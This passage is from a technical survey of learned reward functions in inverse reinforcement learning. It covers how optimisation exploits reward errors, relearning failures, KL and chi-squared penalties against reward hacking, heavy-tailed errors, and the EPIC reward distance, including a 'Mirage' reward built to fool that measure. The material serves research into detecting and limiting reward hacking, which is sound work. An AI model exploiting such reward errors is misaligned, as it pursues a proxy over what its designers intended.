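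These objectives separate information that predicts the labels from information that doesn't, so they don't reliably separate causes from spurious features. If people preferred the longer response in every training comparison, length would predict the labels perfectly. The second predictor would then push length out of the non-causal part, and length could end up in the reward. The method should work better when length is a weak predictor that adds little to the other features, which may be the usual case.

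The dialogue data also came from the Anthropic dataset, in which some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. CausalRM fits one reward to both kinds of label. A feature that helps predict either kind can count as causal, so the method doesn't separate the two motives.

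## Why a well-fitting reward fails when a new policy is trained on it

Researchers usually test a learned reward on data similar to the data they fitted it to. An agent later uses the reward in situations that differ from those data, and any such difference is a distribution shift. The dynamics may change, as when the two doors in the building swapped places. The agent may start somewhere new, reach states that the demonstrator never visited, or lose access to the state it ranked first. Features that used to vary together, like crowds and cobbles, may stop doing so. The people the agent works for may also have a different mix of motives from the demonstrators.

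The optimiser causes a further shift. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour with a high learned reward, so it moves the policy towards states where that reward is too high. This happens even if the town, the starting points and the couriers stay the same.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose the best familiar state has a true reward of 1.0, which the learned reward matches exactly, and a thousand unfamiliar states each have a true reward of 0. The learned reward's errors on the unfamiliar states are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. Most of these errors are too small to change what the agent chooses, but the largest is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.3. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore chooses an unfamiliar state with a learned reward of 1.3 and a true reward of 0 over the familiar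 state worth 1.0.

The chance that at least one of the thousand unfamiliar states looks better than the familiar one is 99.8%. With a hundred unfamiliar states it would be 46%, and with ten it would be 6%. The size of the errors matters even more. If their standard deviation were 0.2, the chance with a thousand states would be only about 0.03%. A test on withheld demonstrations would give a perfect result in all these cases, because the demonstrators never visited the unfamiliar states.

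*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same problem for a simple choice between options. An option with very few samples can look best by luck, even when a better one has plenty of data.

In practice, a neural network tends to make similar errors on similar states, so a thousand states may provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances for an error. To exploit an overrated state, the agent must also be able to reach it. But if it can stay there, it collects the false reward at every step.

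### Low error and high regret

Regret is the true return lost by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. A learned reward can have a small average error on the training distribution and still lead to high regret. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some bad policy uses only transitions that together make up a share ε of the training distribution. If the learned reward is 1 on those transitions and correct everywhere else, its average error is at most ε. But the bad policy is optimal for it, because that policy earns the maximum learned reward at every step. Such a policy is usually easy to find when an environment has far more states than the demonstrations cover.

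Full coverage removes the problem in principle. If every transition has a probability of at least d in the training distribution, the error on any single transition is at most ε/d, and the regret is at most

2ε / (d(1 − γ)).

This condition can still be very demanding. With 1,000 equally common transitions and γ = 0.9, returns can be as high as 10 and the bound is 20,000ε, so guaranteeing a regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.00005.

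The argument shows that a bad reward can fit well, but not that a learner would choose one. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a standard learner can. It fits a reward to n comparisons by maximum likelihood, assuming that the true reward is linear in known features. The error in the weights, measured in the directions in which the compared options differed, shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Yet in one problem with four actions, the policy that maximises the learned reward earns on average at least 0.1 less true reward than the best policy, for every n above 1.

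Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which scores each policy by the lowest expected reward it gets under any weights still plausible given the data. In the same four-action problem, this makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/√n. In the example with a thousand states, subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate would leave the familiar state at 1.0 and lower the unfamiliar state with the highest estimate to about 0.5. Pessimism works if the data cover what a good policy does, even if they don't cover everything else. But the method needs an estimate of how uncertain the learned reward is, and they note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network.

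These theorems are about comparisons, but they are relevant to demonstrations too. Zhu and colleagues treat maximum-entropy IRL as a version of the same problem because it assumes the same exponential choice rule.

### Relearning failures

A relearning failure occurs when a learned reward cannot train a good new policy from scratch, even though the policy trained alongside the reward did well. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied these failures in rewards learned from preferences. The preferences came from a program that chose between pairs of short trajectory segments, using Bradley–Terry probabilities based on a known true reward. The experiments therefore involved one objective and no demonstrations.

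In each round of learning, a policy called the sampler collected segments, the program labelled some pairs, the researchers updated the reward to fit the labels, and the sampler trained on the updated reward. After the last round, the researchers froze the reward and trained a new policy, the relearner, on it from a random starting point. They then measured both policies' returns under the true reward.

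The first environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. Every run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds, but the sampler's total training varied, up to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. Training the sampler for longer improved it but made the relearners worse.

The likely cause is a change in the data. With 1 million steps of training, the compared segments covered the range from low to high true reward fairly well. With 8 million, they were concentrated at the high end, because the sampler had become good early on. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward then overfitted to good behaviour and captured little about the stages between bad and good. A new policy starts out moving at random, and such a reward gives poor guidance at that stage. If this explanation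 is right, the reward might rank the best policy first and still fail to guide a new policy to it.

The second environment was a 20-by-20 grid. A wall with a two-cell gap divided it into inside and outside halves, and the agent earned its reward by staying inside. The researchers used 2,500 comparisons of 30-step segments and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. They computed the relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, so a bad result couldn't be due to poor training.

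With a single neural network as the reward, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both versions, so testing only the samplers would have given no reason to prefer the average.

The samplers rarely went outside, so the data put few constraints on the reward there, and single networks sometimes gave very high values to outside cells. Averaging reduces such errors. In the example with a thousand states, averaging five independent networks would lower the standard deviation of the error from 0.4 to 0.18, and the chance of a false best state would fall from 99.8% to about 0.001%. But networks with the same data and design may well make some of the same errors, and if their errors had a correlation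 of 0.5, the chance would still be about 46%.

In a smaller 10 by 10 grid, however, where the agent only had to reach one corner, relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and training the samplers longer did not noticeably hurt the relearners. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple task the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward, leaving no gap between sampler and relearner, or explores so little that reward learning fails. They also caution that their environments and true rewards were simple, and that ensembles and shorter sampler training may not help in larger systems.

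### Why the original policy hides the defect

The sampler learns from a series of rewards, while the relearner gets only the last one. The sampler may have learned to run from an early version of the reward, when the data still contained plenty of clumsy behaviour, so the final version only has to maintain that skill. Also, if the sampler moves into a region that the reward overrates, the next comparisons can include that region and lower its reward. Once the researchers freeze the reward, a new policy can exploit any remaining error.

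McKinney and colleagues therefore argue that a method tested only on its sampler is at most a way of learning a policy. That may be enough for a designer who needs a policy only for the training environment and can discard the reward, but not for one who wants to retrain with a better algorithm or transfer the task to a different machine.

The same concern applies to adversarial IRL, which also trains a reward and a policy together. But the failure is not inevitable there. McKinney and colleagues note that new policies trained on rewards from f-IRL (Ni and colleagues) matched the demonstrator.

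Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, obtained fairly encouraging results with a different method, in which they learn a correction to a hand-written reward. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and collect simulated preferences between its trajectories and those of a fixed reference policy. When the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, they favour lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one.

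The repaired rewards reliably trained new policies with different random seeds. Longer training led to equal or better results in simulations of traffic control and pandemic policy, but eventually made performance worse in a simulation of insulin dosing. A reward can therefore pass a retraining test and still fail under more optimisation. The repaired rewards may have succeeded partly because each comparison pair includes a trajectory from the reference policy, so the data can't narrow to the sampler's best behaviour as they did in HalfCheetah.

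### Keeping the new policy close to the demonstrations

If a reward is unreliable in unfamiliar states, a designer can penalise the new policy for going there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the clearest argument for this. They assume that the learned reward has a correlation of r > 0 with the true one over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In IRL, the natural base policy is the demonstrator's. Let J be a policy's true return and Ĵ its return under the learned reward, both scaled to be averages per step, and let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy π₀. Then

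(J(π) − J(π₀)) / σ ≥ (1/r) [ (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π₀)) / σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ].

The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. It is a sum over all state-action pairs, where each pair contributes the squared difference between the two policies' shares of time there, divided by the base policy's share. The inequality holds for any policy that visits only state-action pairs that the base policy sometimes visits.

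Suppose both rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, where their correlation is r. The learned reward minus r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can move the mean of this difference by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. This limits how much of an apparent improvement can be false.

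For example, suppose a policy spends all its time on a single state-action pair that makes up one in 10,000 of the base policy's steps. Then χ² is 9,999, and with r = 0.9 the penalty is about 44 standard deviations of the learned reward. The policy would look worthwhile only if the learned reward overestimated that pair by an enormous amount.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested such penalties in simulations. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

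| Task | No penalty | Base policy | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on states and actions (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The flawed rewards in these three tasks were hand-written. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a chatbot on a learned reward and treated a larger reward model as the true reward. On that true reward, the chatbot scored 9.16 when trained without a penalty and 16.94 with the χ² penalty, while the base policy scored 16.37. Regularisation prevented most of the damage in all these tests, but the gains over the base policy were sometimes small.

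### Where this protection fails

Many systems penalise only differences in actions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities. Small differences in actions can add up over a long task. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost every penalty based only on actions fails to provide a general guarantee like the one above.

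The paper's guarantee can also be too cautious to be useful. The paper constructs problems where some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but the right-hand side of the inequality is never positive, so a designer who relied on the guarantee would avoid harm but gain nothing.

It is also difficult to measure how far a new policy's behaviour departs from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this difference, χ², by training a classifier to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the resulting policies still entered regions that the base policy never visited, because the classifier had too little training. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength in their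 tests using the true reward, which a designer can't do in practice.

Liu and colleagues propose optimising a policy's return under whichever reward is worst for it, among those with the assumed correlation with the learned reward. Their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and were competitive under the true reward. In their chatbot test, an ensemble of reward models alone improved only slightly on the base policy, so averaging, which worked in the grid with two halves, may not work for larger models.

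A KL penalty can fail even when the designer measures the KL divergence perfectly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time raises the average learned reward by about 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses, producing them once in 100,000 responses gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003. The true quality hardly changes, since almost all the responses are the same as before. In this example the χ² divergence would reveal the problem, because it is about 100,000 in the first case and 100 million in the second.

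Kwa and colleagues proved that optimising with a weak KL penalty increases the true value if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of that value. The two language reward models they examined looked light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice.

Regularisation also works against the main purpose of learning a reward, which is to use it somewhere new. After the swap in the building with two doors, a strong penalty for departing from the demonstrated policy would send the agent into the dead end, even if the learned reward were perfect.

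### When the mix of motives changes

Suppose 90% of a firm's couriers are cautious and take a quiet street on 90% of their trips. The other 10% are in a hurry and take it on 10% of theirs, because they prefer a faster, crowded street. The quiet street then gets 82% of all trips. Under the exponential choice rule, a blended reward fits this share exactly by giving the quiet street an advantage of ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.52 over the crowded one.

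A common fit statistic is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to withheld choices, where lower is better. On further trips by the same mix of couriers, it is 0.47, and no model that ignores who is riding could do better. If the firm changes its staff so that half the couriers are cautious and half are in a hurry, the quiet street gets 50% of the trips, but the model still predicts 82%. The fit statistic rises to 0.96, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving each street a 50% chance.

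More held-out trips from the old staff could not have revealed this, because the pooled data would look exactly the same if every courier took the quiet street 82% of the time. In that firm, changing the mix of staff would make no difference.

The effect on a new policy is larger than the effect on the predictions. A route planner that maximises the blended reward always chooses the quiet street, against the usual preference of 10% of the old staff and 50% of the new. Keeping the planner close to the old demonstrations would only preserve the old split between the streets. The guarantee for regularised policies doesn't cover the hurried couriers, because it requires the learned and true rewards to be positively correlated. With only these two streets, the correlation is 1 for the cautious couriers and −1 for the hurried ones.

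A designer could detect the problem in advance if the records showed who made each trip. The fit statistic is 1.56 on a hurried courier's trips and 0.35 on a cautious courier's. Holding out all the trips of particular couriers and scoring each courier separately would therefore reveal the conflict, which a random sample of trips hides.

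## Comparing rewards directly with the EPIC distance

Since the earliest work on IRL, researchers have evaluated learned rewards by training a new policy on them, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This can expose errors that a test on withheld data misses, but the new policy's behaviour depends on the training algorithm and the environment as well as on the reward.

A good reward can therefore look bad when it is judged by the policy trained on it. In HalfCheetah, a policy trained on the reward that Tien and colleagues fitted to 52,326 comparisons earned a true return of 1,237, while a policy trained on the true reward earned 3,447. The second policy also scored higher under the learned reward, so Tien and colleagues attribute the first policy's low return mostly to a failure of policy training.

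A bad reward can also look good when judged by the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, the learned reward ranked B and C in the wrong order, but the error was undetectable while A was available.

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy. It gives a reward distance, a number for how far apart the two rewards are. EPIC first replaces each reward with a standard representative, so that potential shaping makes no difference, and then measures how strongly the two representatives correlate. In a simple task with five rewards, a shortened version of EPIC compared all 25 pairs in 17 seconds, while training three policies on each reward would have taken about four hours.

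### Removing the shaping

The first step is called canonicalisation. For a reward R, the canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters are random variables. The user of the method draws the states S and S′ independently from one chosen distribution and the action A from another. The second term is therefore the average reward for leaving s′, discounted by one step. The third term subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and the last subtracts a constant.

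Now suppose someone adds shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to R. If m is the average of Φ over the chosen distribution of states, the four terms change as follows:

- R(s, a, s′) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- E[γR(s′, A, S′)] changes by γ²m − γΦ(s′).
- −E[R(s, A, S′)] changes by −γm + Φ(s).
- −E[γR(S, A, S′)] changes by −γ²m + γm.

These changes add up to zero for any Φ. The constants cancel because S and S′ have the same distribution, so Φ has the same average over both.

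Suppose a courier is either at the depot or at a customer's door and can move between them or stay put. The reward is 1 for every step that ends at the door. With γ = 0.9, adding shaping with Φ = 10 at the door and 0 at the depot makes the reward look very different, but both versions have the same canonical reward if the two places are equally likely in the averages.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical reward of both |
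|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Depot to door | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Door to depot | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Door to door | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The shaping cancels for any choice of the two distributions, but broad distributions make the result more stable. Suppose there are 10 states and 4 actions, all equally likely, and γ = 0.9. A formula proved by Gleave and colleagues implies that an error of 1 in the reward for a single transition changes the shaping that canonicalisation adds by at most about 0.03 on any transition. If the state distribution put all its probability on one state, the same error on the transition from that state to itself could change the added shaping by almost 0.5.

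### From correlation to distance

The second step needs a coverage distribution, which is the distribution of transitions over which the comparison takes place. If ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over this distribution, the EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlations, so scale, like shaping, doesn't affect the distance. Equivalent rewards are therefore always at distance 0.

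In the example with A, B and C, suppose the true rewards for arriving at them are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. If all three are equally common in the coverage distribution, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. The rollout method would show no difference as long as A is available.

The averages in the canonical reward do not depend on the dynamics, because S′ is drawn independently of the state and the action. EPIC therefore uses a reward's values on transitions that are impossible in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because those transitions may become possible if the dynamics change.

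In the building with two doors, the advantage led an agent the wrong way after the doors were swapped. If the coverage distribution makes every combination of state, action and next state equally likely, the canonical versions of the advantage and the true reward have a correlation of about 0.20, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.63. The shaped reward that takes the next state as an input is at distance 0 from the true reward. EPIC therefore distinguishes the advantage from the shaped reward without anyone swapping the doors, even though both lead to the same behaviour as the true reward in the original building.

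Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a 3 by 3 grid. Under two rewards, called Path and Cliff, the best route runs along the middle row if every move goes as intended. But Cliff has a penalty of 4 for falling off the edge beside that row. If the agent often slips, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row instead and incurs a penalty of 1, while the best policy for Path stays in the middle. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, even though the coverage distribution contained only transitions without slips.

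A simpler method is to correlate the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. This works when all episodes start in the same state. Otherwise, shaping subtracts an amount, Φ(s₀), that varies with each episode's starting state. In a task where an agent moves along a line towards the middle, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between a reward and its own shaped version, while EPIC's estimate was below 0.001.

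Correlating returns can have an advantage over EPIC when the rewards have similar shaping. In tests with Hopper, a one-legged robot, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between every running reward and every backflip reward. Correlating returns gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction, which seems a sensible distinction.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If R is the true reward and D is its distance from the learned one, the regret of following the learned reward's optimal policy is at most

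16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward, measured as its root mean square over the coverage distribution. K describes how well that distribution covers the transitions the two optimal policies make. It must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its coverage probability is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step.

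The proof starts much like the one for the full-coverage bound in the last section. The regret is at most 2K/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the two rewards. After Gleave and colleagues scale the canonical rewards to the same size, their average difference is at most 2D. Converting back to the original scale multiplies the bound by 4‖R‖₂, because the canonical reward is a sum of four terms, none of them typically larger than R. Multiplying 2, 2 and 4 gives the factor of 16 in the bound.

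If the coverage distribution gives every transition the same probability, K never needs to be larger than the number of transitions, |S|²|A|. The guarantee then holds under any dynamics and from any starting point, which testing a single policy could not establish.

The price is that the bound can be extremely loose. With 10 states and 4 actions, K can reach 400. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then

16 × 400 × ‖R‖₂D / 0.1 = 64,000‖R‖₂D.

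Suppose the true reward is always either 1 or −1, so that ‖R‖₂ = 1. Returns then lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can have a regret above 20. The bound is tighter than this only if D is below 20/64,000, or about 0.0003, which requires a correlation above 0.9999998. Even with K = 1, the smallest value possible, D would have to be below 0.125.

Choosing a coverage distribution closer to the optimal policies' behavior makes K smaller. But this requires some idea of how those policies behave, including the one that is optimal for the learned reward, and EPIC was meant to avoid having to find that policy.

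A large distance also does not guarantee high regret, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could do so in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that STARC, a later family of distances, provides both an upper and a lower bound on regret.

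### The PointMaze experiment

Since the bound is so loose, EPIC's practical value depends on whether its distances predict experimental results. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared four learned rewards with the true one. The first was learned by regression on the true reward's values and the second from preferences between short trajectories. The other two were learned by adversarial IRL (AIRL), one as a function of the state only and the other as a function of the state and action. A program generated all the data from one known reward, so the data didn't mix motives.

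They measured each distance with three coverage distributions from the training maze, generated by random actions, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two at random. They then trained nine new policies on each reward in the training maze and nine more in a test maze with the wall in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better. The last row shows a reward they designed to produce a misleading distance.

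| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
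| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

In both mazes, the EPIC distance separates the two learned rewards that trained good policies from the two that did not. The four rewards rank in the same order under all three coverage distributions. In a separate analysis, Gleave and colleagues measured the rewards repeatedly during learning and found that distance and regret rose and fell together.

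The test maze also shows why returns are an imperfect way to judge a reward. Policies trained on the preference-based reward did better there than policies trained on the true reward, and the 95% intervals (−5.22 to −4.88 and −7.14 to −5.82) don't overlap. No reward can represent the task better than the true one, so the difference must come from how easily the training algorithm could use each reward.

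The results depend on reasonable coverage. When Gleave and colleagues deliberately took transitions only from a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward was 0.71 from the true reward, further than the AIRL reward on states and actions, which was 0.56 from it.

Four learned rewards in one maze are also weak evidence, particularly since two were very good and two very bad. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested four methods that improve a reward over several rounds without demonstrations, and found a less favourable result on a wider set of tasks. The rewards stayed at a distance of about 0.7 from the benchmark's own reward, nearly as far as random ones. Distance was almost unrelated to benchmark score, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on one set of ten tasks and +0.08 on four simulated robots, though it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

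The two findings are compatible, because equivalence under all dynamics is a much stricter requirement than success in one environment, and many different rewards can be used to train a robot to run. A distance near 0 is therefore reassuring if the coverage is adequate, but we can't tell from a distance near 0.7 whether a policy trained on the reward will succeed in a particular environment.

### Retraining on AIRL's rewards

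The AIRL rows need a closer look, because state-only AIRL rewards transferred consistently in the original maze test by Fu and colleagues.

In the experiment by Gleave and colleagues, the policy that AIRL trained alongside its state-only reward scored −5.43, nearly as good as a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on AIRL's reward scored −27.3 in the training maze. This is a relearning failure in a reward learned from demonstrations. The wall's new position can't explain the −22.7 in the test maze, because the reward had already failed with the wall in its old place.

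The contrast is even sharper with rewards on states and actions. AIRL's own policy scored −5.05, slightly better than the policies trained on the true reward. Yet the distances of 0.776 to 0.930 are all above 0.71, so the canonical learned reward correlated negatively with the canonical true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards are reasonable on the transitions its own policy makes but not on those a new policy makes while learning from scratch.

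This doesn't refute the original result. Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation of AIRL and trained their policies with PPO, while Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation. Later researchers who learned AIRL rewards with PPO and retrained with SAC also reported good transfer in mazes. Gleave and colleagues wanted to evaluate distances, so they did not try to get the best out of AIRL, although they did favour it by keeping only the best of five runs. But the large distances suggest that the problem was at least partly in the rewards rather than the retraining. At the very least, AIRL's success in this maze depends on training details that its theory does not cover.

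### A reward built to fool the measure

Mirage, the last row of the table, is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where the reward is higher than at the true goal. That state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall. Random movement rarely reaches it, and the expert has no reason to go there. The distance is therefore only 0.017 under random coverage, smaller than for the regression reward, and practically zero under expert coverage. Yet policies trained on Mirage scored about −30 in both mazes.

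A few samples determine the estimate under random coverage. Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.003 to 0.035, presumably because the estimate depends on how often the random policy happens to come near the mirage.

With the mixed coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward is 0.397, about the same as the state-only AIRL reward's. The expert's actions move the point around the wall, and the random actions then move it off the expert's path. Gleave and colleagues recommend this kind of coverage, which is broad but limited to plausible transitions. They add that any black-box test of a reward, including the rollout method, can find errors only on the transitions it visits.

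Mirage is consistent with the regret bound. A policy that heads for the mirage spends its time on transitions that are very rare in the random coverage, so a version of the bound for this case would need a very large K. The reported distance does not include K, so someone who reads only the 0.017 cannot tell how much of the new policy's behaviour the comparison has covered.

### A motive that is rarely at stake

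Mirage had an extra source of reward in a place the coverage distribution rarely reached. A missing motive can go unnoticed in the same way, though this is an illustration, not a published result.

Suppose a demonstrator has two motives whose canonical rewards, C₁ and C₂, are uncorrelated over the coverage distribution, and the true canonical reward is their sum. The learner has found the first motive exactly and omitted the second. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards, the correlation between the learned reward and the true one is

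ρ = σ₁ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

If the two motives have equal spread, ρ is 0.71 and the EPIC distance is 0.38, which is a clear warning. But if the second motive has a tenth of the first one's spread, ρ is 0.995 and the distance is only 0.05.

A learned reward can even have the second motive backwards. With C₁ − C₂ in place of C₁ + C₂, the correlation is

ρ = (σ₁² − σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

This gives a distance of 0.71 when the spreads are equal, but only 0.10 when one spread is a tenth of the other. The preference-based reward in PointMaze had distances between 0.057 and 0.100, and it trained good policies.

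A motive with a small spread can still be important. Suppose the first motive is speed, with a spread of 1, and the second is to avoid riding into pedestrians. If a near miss subtracts 10 points but happens on only one transition in 10,000, the second motive's spread is 0.1. A reward that reverses the second motive's sign adds 10 points for every near miss. A courier's own riding would rarely earn those points, but an agent trained on the reward would look for crowds to earn more of them.

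The remedy is to change the coverage distribution. If near misses made up half of the transitions and the first motive's spread stayed at 1, the second motive's spread would be 5. Omitting the second motive would then give a distance of 0.63, and reversing it would give 0.98. But random actions or a careful demonstrator will supply few near misses, so the designer has to know which situations to include, and so must already suspect that the motive exists.

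EPIC distances also obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Pooled demonstrations have no single true reward to compare with, but one can measure the distance from a blended reward to each motive's own reward. If two groups have uncorrelated motives, their rewards are 0.71 apart, so no blended reward can be closer than about 0.35 to both, whatever method produced it. (The closest a reward can actually get to both is 0.38, which the sum of the two rewards achieves if they have equal spread.) If the groups want exactly opposite things, their rewards are 1 apart, and every blended reward is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

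The choice of reference matters in the same way when a learner separates the demonstrators. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used EPIC on a task where a robot arm can reach a target in several configurations. The true reward depends only on the distance from the fingertip to the target. Rewards learned from demonstrations in a single configuration penalise the others, so each was far from the true reward. Combining them by taking the highest reward for each transition lowered the EPIC distance. Each separate reward may have described its own demonstrators' movements fairly, and the distances were large because the reference reward did not distinguish between configurations.

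### Rewards learned from noisy preferences

Tien and colleagues applied EPIC to their rewards for assistive robots. The rewards came from preference labels and a single known reward, not from demonstrations. They measured each distance twice, once over the transitions they had used to learn the reward and once over the transitions that occurred when they trained a policy on it.

In the feeding task, they compared rewards learned from perfect labels with rewards learned from simulated people who choose somewhat randomly. In a second comparison, they varied the size of the reward network, and in a third, they hid information about the food from the reward model.

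| Learned reward | Distance, reward-learning data | Distance, policy-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

On the reward-learning data, the rewards from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than those from perfect labels, although they led to worse policies. On the states that optimisation reached, the rewards from perfect labels looked closer. The differences are small and come from averages over three runs, so this comparison alone would not be convincing.

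The results for network size follow the same pattern, with larger numbers. The larger network matched the true reward slightly better on its training data. On the states that mattered for the new policy, it was as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be. The smaller network did somewhat better on those states, but it was still much further from the true reward there than on its training data.

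The coverage in the first column seemed reasonable, since Tien and colleagues generated it by mixing an expert policy with random actions, much as Gleave and colleagues recommend. That mixture exposed Mirage in a small maze, but it was not enough for a robot arm with many joints, where a new policy can reach states unlike any that the expert or random actions produce. The second column gives the better warning, but it requires training a policy on the learned reward, which removes EPIC's main practical advantage.

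EPIC did give the right answer in advance when the food was hidden from the reward model. The distance on the reward-learning data was already 0.684, compared with 0.165 when the food was included in the model's input. The true reward depends partly on where the food goes, and the data contained many cases of spilled food, so the missing information mattered on familiar transitions as well as new ones. As in the earlier illustration, a missing motive produces a large distance if it often affected the true reward in the coverage distribution.

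### When the true reward is unknown

All these experiments compared a learned reward with a known one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes distances as particularly suitable for datasets that include the true rewards. A designer who needs IRL usually doesn't know the true reward, since knowing it would make IRL unnecessary.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The first is to put a lot of effort into one good stand-in for the true reward, for example by fitting a reward to a very large set of human data. Other researchers can then compare it with rewards that took less effort to learn. By the triangle inequality, if the stand-in is within 0.10 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.05 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. Someone still has to establish the 0.10, which takes at least some access to the true reward.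 In the illustration with pedestrians, a distance of 0.10 was enough to hide a reversed motive.

The second suggestion is to learn rewards with several methods or datasets and see which rewards are close together. Gleave and colleagues argue that a large cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods produced similar results. If researchers could examine one reward in the cluster closely enough to trust it, the regret bound would give some assurance about the rewards close to it.

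Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a mistake. If every method learns from the same pooled demonstrations and assumes a single reward, they may well all learn the same blend. A designer could learn more by fitting a separate reward to each courier's trips and computing the distances between those rewards. Two well-separated clusters would suggest two motives. But couriers with the same motive can also end up with distant rewards, because each courier's trips leave part of the reward undetermined, as in the town with two roads.

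## Reward distances proposed after EPIC

EPIC's averages include transitions that are impossible in the training environment. A learner has no data on these transitions, so the rewards it assigns them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Including such transitions can make a good learned reward score badly under EPIC.

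### Using a model of the dynamics

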